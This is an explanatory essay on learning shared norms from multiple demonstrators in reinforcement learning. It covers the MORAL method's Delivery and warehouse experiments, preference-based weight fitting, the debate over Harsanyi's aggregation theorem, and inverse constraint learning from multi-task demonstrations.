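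The exact percentages depend on assumptions that the experiments did not meet. The theorem assumes unnormalised rewards, weights that add up to one, and an entropy bonus of exactly the right size. Peschl used normalised rewards, limited the weights without fixing their sum, and multiplied the entropy bonus by 0.25. These differences can multiply all the exponents by a common factor. In the first row of the table, doubling the exponents would reduce breaking from 1.7 to 0.06 per cent, and halving them would raise it to 8.6 per cent. The three options would stay in the same order, but how strictly the robot respects the shared norm depends on a scale that neither expert chose.

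### How many vases the robots broke

Peschl first combined only the two learned rewards, leaving deliveries out. He tuned the robot towards ten different ratios of tiles cleaned to people helped, from about 1:6 to 6:1. The number of broken vases stayed close to zero throughout, as one would expect if both rewards contained an aversion to breaking them. However, the runs may have covered only a narrow range of weights on the two rewards. Peschl notes that small differences in the weights could lead to very different behaviour, so even a large change in the ratio may have needed only a small change in the weights.

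The imitating policies provide separate evidence that each reward discouraged breaking vases before the two were combined. For both experts, the number of vases broken per episode fell during training from peaks as high as 1.4 to roughly 0.2.

He also compared the combined robot with one he trained on hand-written points for helping and cleaning, with no penalty for breaking vases. The second robot did slightly more of both jobs but broke far more vases, up to about 1.4 per episode. Peschl attributes the combined robot's slightly lower output to its detours around vases. The comparison shows that the recordings contained useful information that the hand-written points lacked. It cannot show how much was lost in learning, which would require a comparison with a robot trained on the experts' actual points, including the penalty for breaking vases.

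Adding deliveries to the task changed the results. Peschl and colleagues tried every combination of target ratios from 1 to 3 for delivering, helping and cleaning. The resulting robots made roughly three to six deliveries per episode and, according to the thesis, broke between about 0.1 and 0.8 vases. Robots that gave more weight to delivering broke more vases.

The experts' original points show why. Suppose delivering has a weight of v and the two experts share the remaining 1 − v. Only the experts' rewards include the vases, so the robot loses 1 − v points for breaking a vase and gains v for a delivery. With equal weights of one third, breaking a vase cancels out two deliveries. With v = 0.6, the robot loses only 0.4 for a vase, so it gains by stepping on one whenever this allows an extra delivery. The learned rewards are on a different scale, so the tipping point in the experiment will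 have been at a different v, but raising v still makes the robot more willing to break vases.

A robot that breaks 0.8 vases per episode breaks eight every ten episodes, which most residents would not accept from a courier. Peschl and colleagues point out that with suitable weights, some robots delivered a reasonable number of packages and still avoided the vases, but somebody has to find those weights. Both experts avoided vases, but after a third reward that ignores vases was added, the robots reliably avoided them only with some weights.

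Peschl also thinks a reward learned from recorded demonstrations is easier to check than a hand-written one. People can look through the recordings to check that nobody breaks vases regularly. To find out what a hand-written reward encourages, they would first have to train a policy on it, which takes a lot of computation.

### What else the two experts had in common

Besides avoiding vases, both experts delivered few packages, because neither had any reason to. Each made only about one delivery per episode, apparently by accident, although the grid had twelve addresses. A well-trained AIRL reward is low for whatever the expert rarely does, and both experts rarely delivered a package even when they stood next to an address. Both learned rewards should therefore discourage deliveries, just as they discourage stepping on vases.

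Changing the weights between the experts would not show whether a norm explains what they both avoid, since they both avoid it either way. The recordings cannot rule out that one expert might be avoiding deliveries out of respect for other people's post. The robot delivered packages only because Peschl had written a reward for deliveries that could outweigh the experts' apparent reluctance. If the owner later wanted the robot to water plants, and neither expert had ever done so, the normative prior would count against watering too. The experiment therefore extracted everything that both experts avoided, including the robot's own job, and relied on the designer to know which part was a norm.

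### How far the evidence goes

The experts were programs with an identical penalty of one point per vase. Two people would rarely care about vases to exactly the same extent, and one might make exceptions, for example if somebody behind the vases urgently needed help. The experts also shared only one norm, which concerned a single type of object that the robot could see directly. The experiment did not test experts who share several norms that conflict with each other, or a norm that depends on what happened ten steps earlier.

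Peschl trained one reward for each expert and kept both fixed while he varied the weights, so the many combinations of weights are not independent tests of norm learning. In the warehouse, rewards learned from the same recordings had differed considerably between runs. A second pair of rewards for Delivery might also have penalised vases more or less heavily, and the results do not show by how much.

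Peschl and colleagues also report that performance dropped when they trained new policies on finished AIRL rewards. During AIRL, the classifier only has to distinguish the expert from the current policy, and it gets little correction for situations that policy no longer reaches. A new policy starts from scratch and may reach those situations, where the reward can be badly wrong. Peschl and colleagues conclude that the learned rewards are entangled with the situations that the imitating policy visited. In the thesis, Peschl still judged the new policies in Delivery to be close enough to the original demonstrations.

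This weakness could particularly affect prohibitions. Towards the end of training, neither the expert nor its imitator steps on many vases, so the classifier receives few examples of what it should penalise. The low number of broken vases in the runs without deliveries suggests that the penalty persisted in this case. The penalty would be less reliable for a norm that people break once in ten thousand steps.

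No one seems to have independently reproduced the Delivery results so far, but later researchers have taken up parts of the design. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) also builds on AIRL and starts from two distinct sets of expert recordings, but it uses them to generate a range of policies between the two experts. It aims for a good selection of compromises and does not focus mainly on whether the experts share a prohibition.

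Shah and colleagues come closer to the original question. Their program represents what the demonstrators share as hard constraints and keeps each group's preferences in a separate set of reward weights. In Delivery, the vases are not represented separately, and a large enough reward for deliveries can outweigh avoiding them. A separate constraint would stay in force however much the owner values deliveries, and a person could inspect it and remove it if it turned out to be only a habit. But a program that produces such constraints has to decide which shared gaps in the recordings to turn into constraints, and theirs, as we saw, also forbade some harmless tiles.

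## Fitting the shared prior to particular values

Somebody has to choose the weights on the Delivery robot's three rewards. The owner could set them by hand, but nobody can tell in advance what a weight of 0.4 on the helper's learned reward will make the robot do. The warehouse runs showed that even a small change can matter a lot.

Most people would find it easier to watch two recordings of the robot and say which they prefer. The second stage of MORAL works out the weights from these answers while it trains the robot.

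### A loop of training and questions

The program keeps a probability distribution over all the weights it permits. No weight may be negative, and the squares of the weights may add up to at most 1. At the start, every permitted combination is equally probable. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It averages the weights over the current distribution and uses the averages to combine the rewards into one.
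2. It trains the robot on the combined reward for a fixed number of steps.
3. It shows a person two trajectories from this training and asks which is better.
4. It revises the distribution in the light of the answer.

In Delivery, Peschl and colleagues spread 25 questions over eight million training steps, or one question every 6,400 episodes. When the weights change, the robot keeps what it has learned.

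To revise the distribution, the program needs a model of how a person's answers depend on the weights. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(w · r(A)) / (exp(w · r(A)) + exp(w · r(B)))

Here r(A) lists the total of each reward over trajectory A, and w · r(A) is the weighted sum of those totals. If A and B have the same weighted sum, the person is equally likely to choose either. The model allows for some mistakes, so the person chooses A about 73 per cent of the time if its sum is 1 point higher, and about 95 per cent of the time if it is 3 points higher. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of every set of weights by the probability of that answer under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to one.

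Suppose there are no deliveries and only three possible sets of weights. In trajectory A the robot helps, which earns 2 points from the helper's reward and none from the cleaner's. In trajectory B it cleans, which earns none from the helper's reward and 2 from the cleaner's. The person prefers A.

| Weights (helper, cleaner) | Probability before | Probability of this answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
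| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The average weight on the helper's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.61, and the robot resumes training with a slightly stronger incentive to help. If the person gives the same answer again, the average rises to 0.68. If they choose cleaning the second time, the average returns to 0.5, but the distribution differs from the original. Equal weights now have a probability of 0.41, because the two conflicting answers suggest that the person cares about both jobs to a similar extent.

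The larger the rewards, the more a single answer counts. If both trajectories had earned 20 points instead of 2, one answer in favour of helping would have left the last row with a probability of about four in a million. One careless answer could then almost rule out the weights that the person wants. This is one reason Peschl and colleagues normalise the learned rewards before this stage. When Peschl multiplied the task reward in the warehouse by ten, the results varied much more from run to run.

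When rewards are real-valued, the program cannot list every set of weights in a table. It approximates the distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the permitted weights that visits probable ones more often.

### Choosing what to ask

The program learns little from a question if it could have predicted the answer, so MORAL looks for pairs of trajectories where either answer would rule out many weights. For each pair, it averages 1 − P(A preferred to B) over the current distribution over weights, does the same for 1 − P(B preferred to A), and takes the smaller average as the pair's score. There are too many pairs to check them all, so the program samples some during training and asks about the highest-scoring pair it has found since the last question.

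With the formula above, this rule would have an odd consequence. The two averages would always add up to 1, so no pair could score more than one half. Two identical trajectories would reach that maximum, even though comparing them teaches the program nothing. But when Peschl and colleagues sample the weights, they replace the formula with a simpler one:

min(1, exp(w · (r(A) − r(B))))

If the program also uses this version to choose questions, a pair of trajectories scores zero when the two are identical or when one is better under all the weights still being considered. The program then has no reason to ask whether the robot should needlessly break a vase, because both experts' rewards already penalize it. It can save its questions for choices the experts disagree on, such as whether to help or to clean.

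### How closely the robots followed the answers

The "person" in these experiments was a program with a target ratio of people helped, deliveries and tiles cleaned. It chose whichever trajectory came closer to the ratio, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of proportions. After 25 answers, most robots had a divergence close to zero, and the largest values were around 0.04. For example, with a target of 1:2:3, one robot helped about three people, made five deliveries and cleaned seven tiles per episode, a divergence of about 0.004.

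The program answers by comparing proportions. If the target is equal shares, it prefers a trajectory with one delivery, one person helped and one clean tile to a trajectory with six, five and six, although few owners would. The robots still worked hard, because non-negative weights on these rewards can favour one job over another but cannot favour doing less of everything. A low divergence therefore shows that a robot divided its work as requested, but the counts are needed to see how much it did.

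The simulated person also ignored vases. Peschl calls this choice arbitrary and notes that the answers could have taken vases into account. An owner who cared about vases could have used some of the 25 answers to lower the weight on deliveries, but the experiment did not test this.

When Peschl and colleagues compared the chosen questions with random ones, the chosen ones left less than half as much divergence on average once there were more than ten questions. Random questions did worse with 50 answers than with 25. Peschl suspects that once a robot has settled into a routine, two random trajectories look much alike, so the answers keep reinforcing the program's current estimate. With very few questions, though, random ones did better. Peschl attributes this to informative answers moving the average weights a long way to one side, so that the program needs further answers to bring them back.

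To imitate human error, the researchers replaced some of the answers with coin tosses. With 50 questions in Delivery, the divergence rose sharply when 10 per cent of the answers were random, then levelled off. Even with 30 per cent random answers, the chosen questions gave slightly better results than random questions answered without errors. But a coin toss is right half the time, so only about 15 per cent of the answers were wrong in that case. The errors also had no pattern, whereas people may get tired, or change their minds once they see what the robot can do. These experiments do not show how well MORAL would work under those conditions.

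People may also be unable to choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the person answer that A is better, B is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in a different respect. Researchers often discard incomparable pairs, but Drago and colleagues argue that these pairs are informative because they show where objectives conflict.

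In their model, a person is more likely to call A and B incomparable when the differences between them vary more across objectives. In the earlier pair, A is 2 points ahead on helping and 2 points behind on cleaning. One permissible choice of settings is 1 for sensitivity to conflict, 0.5 for the tendency to answer "equally good", and 0 for the tendency to answer "incomparable". With these settings, the person calls the pair incomparable about 82 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model with equal weights, the person would choose A or B with equal probability.

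This matters for MORAL because it is designed to select pairs on which the rewards conflict. The most informative questions for the program may be the ones a thoughtful person would least like to answer. Adding the fourth answer also makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements keeps the fitting problem convex, so a program that improves its fit step by step may get stuck at a solution that isn't the best.

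### The comparison with preference learning alone

The robot might not need demonstrations at all, since Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a neural network can learn a reward from comparisons alone. Peschl and colleagues tested that method against MORAL in the burning warehouse, which their paper calls Emergency. The simulated person preferred the trajectory in which the robot saved more people, and broke ties by time at the extinguisher. The results are averages over three runs.

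| | People saved (of 6) | Steps at the extinguisher (of 75) | Comparisons | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.08 | 25 | 6 million, including AIRL |
| Preference learning alone | 5.62 | 12.32 | 1,000 | 12 million |

Both robots saved nearly everybody, but MORAL's robot spent more than three times as long at the extinguisher. Ten comparisons were enough for it to save people consistently, and the other fifteen mostly increased the time it spent at the extinguisher.

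However, MORAL had large advantages. It received the hand-written reward for the extinguisher and a reward learned from 50 recordings of rescues, so it needed the 25 answers only to determine how much each should count. The other method had neither the task reward nor the recordings, so it had to learn both goals from comparisons, using a single network. Peschl and colleagues suspect that this network partly lost what it had learned about the extinguisher as it learned to value rescues. Peschl also left out an optional part of the other method, a group of networks whose disagreements help to select useful questions. He advises readers to interpret the result with care.

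The comparison shows that demonstrations and a written task reward can replace many answers, but not that MORAL learns more from the same information. A fairer test would start the other method from the same demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues had already combined comparisons with demonstrations for a single expert.

In Delivery, preference learning did not learn to avoid vases when the target favoured helping or cleaning. But the researchers had defined success as matching the average results of MORAL's own robot, so preference learning could at best equal MORAL. The simulated person measured this match by squared differences in deliveries, people helped, tiles cleaned and vases broken. Squaring makes a difference of three people count nine times as much as a difference of one vase, so the person's answers contained little information about vases. Peschl and colleagues' explanation, that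 trajectories with fewer broken vases rarely came up in the questions, may also be right.

### When somebody asks for broken vases

A person who can tune a robot can also try to misuse it. Peschl and colleagues simulated someone who always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases, and gave the program 25 of these preferences. Averaged over three runs, the robot nevertheless broke fewer vases as training went on. This test used only the two rewards learned from the experts, not the reward for deliveries.

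Suppose the robot can do one of three things, with these scores from the helper's and the cleaner's rewards:

- help: (2, 0)
- clean: (0, 2)
- break a vase: (−1, −1)

With weights w₁ and w₂, the totals are 2w₁ for helping, 2w₂ for cleaning and −(w₁ + w₂) for breaking a vase. If neither weight is negative and at least one is positive, breaking a vase has a negative total and the other two totals are zero or more. A hostile person can make the robot help more or clean more, but no permitted weights make it prefer to break a vase.

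Such answers could still do some harm. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would choose breaking over helping only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a person with weights of 0.05 and 0.05. After 25 such answers, the program's estimates of both weights should therefore be tiny. The robot also earns a fixed bonus for varied behaviour, so it acts more randomly when all its other rewards shrink. It would then break more vases by accident, though it still wouldn't seek them out. In the experiment, any such effect was too weak to stop the number of broken vases from falling.

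The protection disappears if one expert likes broken vases. If breaking scores (−1, 3), the other scores stay the same and the weights add up to 1, then breaking totals 3w₂ − w₁ and cleaning totals 2w₂. Breaking therefore beats both cleaning and helping once w₂ exceeds 0.5. A hostile person would only have to get the program to give the second expert more weight than the first. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that the protection requires every learned reward to lead to safe behaviour when used alone.

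Even if no expert likes broken vases, a high enough weight on deliveries has the same effect, as we saw in Delivery. If a shortcut over a vase earns three delivery points instead of two but loses one point of the experts' combined reward, it scores higher overall once deliveries have more than half of the total weight.

A person who keeps choosing the trajectory with more broken vases will often be choosing the one with more deliveries too. The program will then raise the weight on deliveries, because its weights allow that explanation of the choices. The experiment left out the task reward, which removed the easiest way for a hostile person to succeed. A robot at work would normally have a task reward, so the test is weak evidence of how safe such a robot would be from a hostile owner.

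### What a weighted sum guarantees

Peschl gives a more general reason for combining the experts' rewards by a weighted sum. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one expert's reward without doing worse on another's. If a robot helps five people and cleans three tiles when it could have helped five and cleaned four, its policy is not Pareto-optimal. Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights rules out such policies, because the better policy always has a higher total.

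The thesis also contains a theorem in the other direction. If the frontier (the set of results that Pareto-optimal policies achieve) is convex, then every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected weighted sum for some weights. Roughly, a convex frontier bulges outwards without dents. Somebody who can adjust the weights can then reach every sensible compromise. Peschl presents this as a version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, and describes MORAL as a practical implementation of it.

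The theorem as printed in the thesis doesn't specify the sign of the weights, but the sign matters. With a negative weight on the cleaner's reward, the robot would avoid cleaning a tile even if it had nothing else to do. With a weight of zero, it would have no reason to prefer cleaning four tiles over cleaning none, or the reverse. MORAL rules out negative weights. It also trains on an average over many sets of weights, so an exact zero is unlikely, although a very small weight may have much the same effect.

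Convexity can fail if the robot has only a few policies to choose from. In the warehouse example, no weights selected the compromise policy that saved three people. Peschl notes that letting the robot draw a policy at random at the start of each episode removes the problem. But like the coin toss in that example, this helps only someone who cares about averages.

The theorem also assumes that the experts agree about how the world works. Suppose the helper is sure that tomorrow will be dry, and the cleaner is sure that it will rain. Both would welcome a robot that helps if it is dry and cleans if it rains, because each expects to get her way. A robot with fixed weights has no reason to base its choice on the weather. Peschl mentions this limitation and assumes for simplicity that the experts share beliefs.

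Pareto optimality does not require comparable scales. If we multiply the cleaner's reward by ten and divide its weight by ten, the robot behaves the same. But we can read the weights as shares of influence only if the scales are comparable. If the cleaner's reward is ten times too large, "equal" weights give the cleaner ten elevenths of the influence. MORAL's normalisation is one way to make the scales comparable, but nothing shows that it is the fair one.

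Even when all these conditions hold, Pareto optimality is a weak standard. A robot that only helps or only cleans can meet it. Pareto optimality is also defined in terms of the learned rewards, so if these misrepresent what the couriers want, there may be an alternative that both couriers would prefer to a Pareto-optimal robot's behavior.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the quarrel over it

Harsanyi's own theorem is more ambitious because it concerns a complete ranking of outcomes from better to worse, including lotteries in which chance decides the outcome. Greaves sets out its conditions for a fixed group of people in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each person's ranking of lotteries must obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and so must the overall ranking. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it must be at least as good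 overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it must be better overall.

If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, we can assign each outcome a number, called its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so that the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem shows that the overall ranking follows a sum of the individuals' utilities, with a suitable scale for each person. These scales are the same for every choice, whereas in Peschl's version each Pareto-optimal policy may have its own weights.

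Harsanyi believed he had found a new argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but objected that nothing in it connects these utilities to well-being.

Suppose a resident is indifferent between an hour of help for certain and a coin toss between a full day of help and none. If no help has a utility of 0 and a full day has a utility of 1, the hour must have a utility of 0.5. But she may dislike gambling, and the hour may add only a quarter as much to her well-being as a full day would. Now suppose there are two such residents, and the robot can give each of them an hour or give one of them a full day. The utilities add up to 1 either way, so somebody who added up utilities would be indifferent. A utilitarian would give one resident the full day, because total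 well-being would then be 1 rather than 0.5.

Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", replying that the objection presupposes a scale of well-being that nobody had defined. We may know that a full day of help is better for the resident than an hour, but "a quarter as much" has no clear meaning until somebody says how to measure well-being. In her view, earlier utilitarians used the word without settling how to measure it, and Harsanyi was entitled to settle that by looking at choices between lotteries.

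Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer the objection while keeping an independent scale. They start with a utilitarian who ranks outcomes by total well-being when no chance is involved, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries under Harsanyi's conditions. The utilitarian then ranks the same outcomes both by total well-being and by a sum of utilities, so the two sums must agree.

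In the example, the two sums rank outcomes differently. Each resident's utility is the square root of her well-being. Two residents with a well-being of 0.25 each have the same total well-being as two residents with 0.5 and 0, so the utilitarian must rank the outcomes equally. But their utilities add up to 1 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that if the possible outcomes are varied enough, the two sums can give the same ranking only if utility rises linearly with well-being. Anybody who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

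The argument moves the dispute to the assumption about lotteries. A utilitarian who maximises expected well-being and has only one resident to help prefers the coin toss, with an expected well-being of 0.5, to the certain hour, with only 0.25, even though the resident is indifferent. That preference violates Harsanyi's conditions, but a supporter of Sen could say that the conditions are wrong. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to answer Sen's criticism, not to show that utilitarianism is true.

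Other attempts to answer it have had mixed success. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that Broome and Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think their proposal settled the matter.

Neither reply shows that everyone's well-being should count equally. Weymark (2012), *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter first published in 1991, describes Harsanyi's results as leading to "weighted utilitarian" rules, and Greaves accepts this point. The theorem leaves the weights open, so the owner of a delivery robot cannot use it to decide how much to favour the helper over the cleaner.

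The learned rewards in MORAL are even further from well-being than Harsanyi's utilities. If the robot's moves always succeed, the recordings contain no choices between gambles, so they can't be used to work out von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The maximum-entropy model instead infers the size of a reward difference from how consistently the demonstrator chooses. If a courier helps 99 out of 100 people and walks past the other, the model puts helping about 4.6 points above walking past. For a courier who helps 80 out of 100, the difference is only about 1.4 points, even if she cares more about helping and is just easier to distract. A weighted sum of such rewards doesn't measure how much good the robot does, but it can still be useful for steering the robot, because MORAL adjusts the weights until the robot's behaviour suits the person who answers the questions.

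### One person at the controls

MORAL learns from several demonstrators, but one person resolves their disagreements. Peschl and colleagues write that this stage requires "a single expert" to decide which Pareto-optimal policy the robot should end up with. Peschl mentions voting as an alternative but does not test it.

Letting two people take turns answering would not make MORAL a method for group decisions. In the earlier example, one answer for helping and one for cleaning made equal weights more probable. Because MORAL records who gave each demonstration but not who gave each answer, it would treat two people with firm, opposite views the same as one person who can't decide.

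Each new owner would also have to answer questions while the robot trains again. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to avoid the retraining. Each comparison comes with a stated set of weights, and the program learns a separate reward for each objective and a single policy that takes the weights as an input. An owner could then change the robot's priorities without retraining it, but would again have to express them as numbers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this work from individuals to societies.

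## Different tasks, shared prohibitions

The Delivery robot could not tell why neither expert delivered many packages. The experts' rewards would have been a good clue, because a delivery earned them nothing. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give their program the reward for each task. The program observes experts who do different tasks in the same surroundings and looks for one constraint that all the experts respect.

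Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. An owner could easily forget to mention this because a human helper would already know it. They call their problem inverse constraint learning. Unlike IRL, it starts from a known reward and looks for a constraint that would explain why the expert passed up some of that reward.

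### When avoidance is evidence

Suppose a cook makes sandwiches, and a stack of plates stands between her and the bread. Sweeping the plates onto the floor would save her a minute, but she always lifts them aside. She also never turns on the stove. A program that forbade everything she didn't do would ban both breaking plates and using the stove.

The recordings support these two bans very unequally. Let p be the probability that she would do something during one sandwich if it were allowed. Under a strict ban she would never do it. If she hasn't done it in n sandwiches, the recordings are

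1 / (1 − p)ⁿ

times as probable with the ban as without it. Sweeping the plates away saves time, so p might be 0.9, and after ten sandwiches the ratio is ten billion. The stove is no use for a cold sandwich. With p = 0.01, ten sandwiches give a ratio of only 1.1, and a hundred give 2.7.

Avoiding an act is therefore evidence of a prohibition only if the act would have benefited the demonstrator. The courier who never enters the churchyard has no customers there, so her absence is almost no evidence that entering is prohibited.

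Now the cook fries an egg. She turns on the stove, so doing that can't be banned for every task. The plates are in her way again, and she lifts them aside as before, which is more evidence that breaking them is banned.

All this depends on p, which depends on the goals the program attributes to the cook. If it models her as being in a hurry when she actually enjoys working slowly, it will wrongly infer that many of the shortcuts she skips are prohibited.

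Small ratios like the one for the stove also help explain the harmless tiles that Shah and colleagues found among their forbidden cells. Their program checks each cell that neither walker entered, forbids the one whose ban makes the recordings most probable, and repeats. No such ban can make the recordings less probable, because it only removes untaken trajectories from the sum Z. The program therefore stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. With 20 recordings, banning a cell that has a 5 per cent chance of being crossed in each recording under the model makes the recordings about 2.8 times as probable. If the chance is 50 per cent, the ban makes them about a million times as probable. A high threshold would prevent bans on cells that are rarely useful, but the program would then also miss real prohibitions that few walkers had reason to break.

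### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues do not need anybody to supply p. Their program finds out which acts would pay by training a policy to earn the reward and comparing it with the expert. Let J(π, r) be the total reward that a policy π collects on average, and J(π, c) the total cost it incurs under a candidate constraint c. With a single task, the program starts from some candidate and repeats two steps:

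1. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while incurring no more cost under the current constraint than the expert does.
2. It compares all the policies so far with the expert's policy, π_E, and chooses the constraint that makes the average of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) as large as possible. An extra term keeps this choice from jumping about between rounds.

In step 1, the program trains the policy on the reward r − λc, starting with λ at zero and adjusting it repeatedly during training. It raises λ when the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is below the limit. In MORAL, a valuable enough delivery can outweigh a norm, whereas here more valuable deliveries only lead to a higher λ, because λ keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds the limit.

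In the kitchen, a policy with no constraints sweeps the plates onto the floor. The expert never does this, so the program selects a constraint against breaking plates. The next policy has to lift the plates aside and takes as long as the expert.

Kim and colleagues prove that one of the constraints the program finds leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert. That policy also breaks the true constraint no more than the expert does, apart from an error that shrinks with more rounds. The proof covers only behaviour on this one task. It does not show that the program has found the true constraint, since a constraint that also banned the stove would pass the same test.

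By the standard in step 2, it is even better to ban the stove too. Training often includes a bonus for varied behaviour, which makes the policy try everything occasionally. Suppose the policy breaks plates in 90 per cent of sandwich sessions and turns on the stove in another 1 per cent. A ban on plate-breaking then separates it from the expert by 0.90, while a ban on both acts separates it by 0.91. Taken to its conclusion, this standard forbids everything the expert did not do.

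With several tasks, the program trains one policy per task, all under the same constraint, and chooses the constraint by the policies' combined difference from the experts. It also discards any constraint that an expert breaks on any task. The table shows what happens when we add the fried egg, for which both the policy and the expert always use the stove.

| Candidate ban | Difference on sandwiches | Difference on eggs | Total | Does an expert break it? |
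|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking plates | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | No |
| Using the stove | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.81 | Yes |

The double ban still has the highest total, but the cook violates it when she fries an egg, so the program rejects it and bans only plate-breaking.

The outcome also depends on which constraints the program can express. The cook has never broken the rule "no stove while there is bread on the counter", so if the program can express it, that rule and the ban on breaking plates together reach a total of 1.81 again. To eliminate the stove rule, somebody would have to demonstrate making a toasted sandwich, or the designer would have to allow only simpler constraints.

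*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts the procedure and trains a classifier to distinguish the states the policy visits from those the expert visits.

### One task against ten

Kim and colleagues tested the method on the ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The experts were programs the researchers had trained with the true constraint. In the first tests, the ant earned reward for moving in one direction, and the constraint was either a speed limit or a line it must not cross. The learner searched only among constraints that were linear in the ant's velocity or position, and it found the true limit in both cases. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer found the exact limit, but its policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

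The test with several tasks took place in a maze whose walls the ant could walk through, at a penalty of one point per step. The learner did not know about this penalty, and it could represent almost any constraint with a neural network. It had recordings of experts doing ten tasks, each leading from a starting point on the left to a different cell on the right. The quickest way to every goal was straight through the walls, so the experts' detours were evidence of a constraint.

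A network trained on one task learned walls that did not exist and would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. The researchers also trained ten networks, one per task, but neither the average nor the maximum of their outputs produced a usable map. A network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze, and the policies matched the experts' rewards and violations after one round.

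Combining the networks may have failed because each one learned from a single task. If only one task requires a certain corridor, the other nine networks have no examples of an expert using it, so most of them may treat it as a wall. Their average would then block the corridor despite the one correct network, and their maximum would block it if even one network were wrong. MORAL also learns from each expert separately and combines the results afterwards. In Delivery, the layout was randomized every episode, so both experts encountered many situations, but MORAL could have the same problem in a fixed building where each expert has a regular route.

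The learner trained and performed on the same ten tasks, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about new tasks. A good map of the walls should help with any route through this maze, but most norms have no fixed location that a program could map.

Lindner and colleagues proposed a more cautious approach at about the same time. Their method treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and restricts the robot to mixtures of what the experts did. It works without knowledge of the experts' rewards, which is an advantage if nobody can say what the cook wants. But a robot that had seen only sandwiches and eggs could never make soup, so Kim and colleagues object that the method cannot meaningfully generalise. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, look for a compromise. They score each action by its expected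 reward and its assessed safety, and accept some possibly unsafe steps if these make highly rewarding trajectories much more likely.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues also work out when the demonstrations determine the true constraint exactly. The learner needs as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. The constraint must prevent each expert from earning a higher reward, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Even a six-by-six grid with five actions would require 180 experts.

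They consider this too strong a goal, because a robot only needs to know the constraint in places where its tasks will take it. If the demonstrated tasks are a random sample of the tasks the robot will later face, the number it needs grows in proportion to

log(N/δ) · (2T)² / ε²

where N is the number of candidate constraints, δ the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, T the number of steps in a task, and ε the acceptable error. Going from a million candidates to a million million at most doubles the number of tasks. Halving the acceptable error quadruples it, and so does doubling the length of the tasks.

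The resulting guarantee is an average over tasks, so a robot could meet it and still be dangerous on a rare task. The guarantee also stops holding when the robot moves to a different kind of work, because the old tasks are no longer a sample of the new ones.

### Cheaper paths not taken

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had already used a stricter form of the rule about tempting acts. They assume that the expert takes the safe path with the best score, and that the learner knows how to calculate the score. Any path with a better score must then be unsafe, or the expert would have taken it. The program samples such paths and looks for a map that marks each cell as safe or unsafe. On this map, every cell the expert entered must be safe, and each better-scoring path must contain at least one unsafe cell.

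In a small example, experts take the shortest safe path between points on a five-by-five grid, where some cells form an unsafe U-shape. Each cell can be safe or unsafe, so there are about 33.6 million possible maps. The table shows how many remain.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the experts' paths | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using cheaper paths as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

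The experts' own paths can only show that cells are safe. Any path that would have served an expert's task better than the one the expert took must contain an unsafe cell, and after four demonstrations these better paths reduce 256 maps to three. No further task can separate the three maps, because they differ in two cells and every better path that enters one of those cells also enters the other. At least one of the two cells is unsafe.

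The learner also gains little from a more efficient path if it is long, because any cell on it could be the unsafe one. To be certain that a particular cell is unsafe, the learner needs a path that is safe everywhere else, so the path has to enter and leave the unsafe area within a single step. Chou and colleagues prove that a learner can be certain only about an outer rim of the unsafe area. The rim is no wider than the distance the robot covers in one step, and in continuous time it shrinks to the boundary. If a robot moves one metre at a time around a pond ten metres wide, the learner can infer with certainty at most that the outermost metre is off limits.

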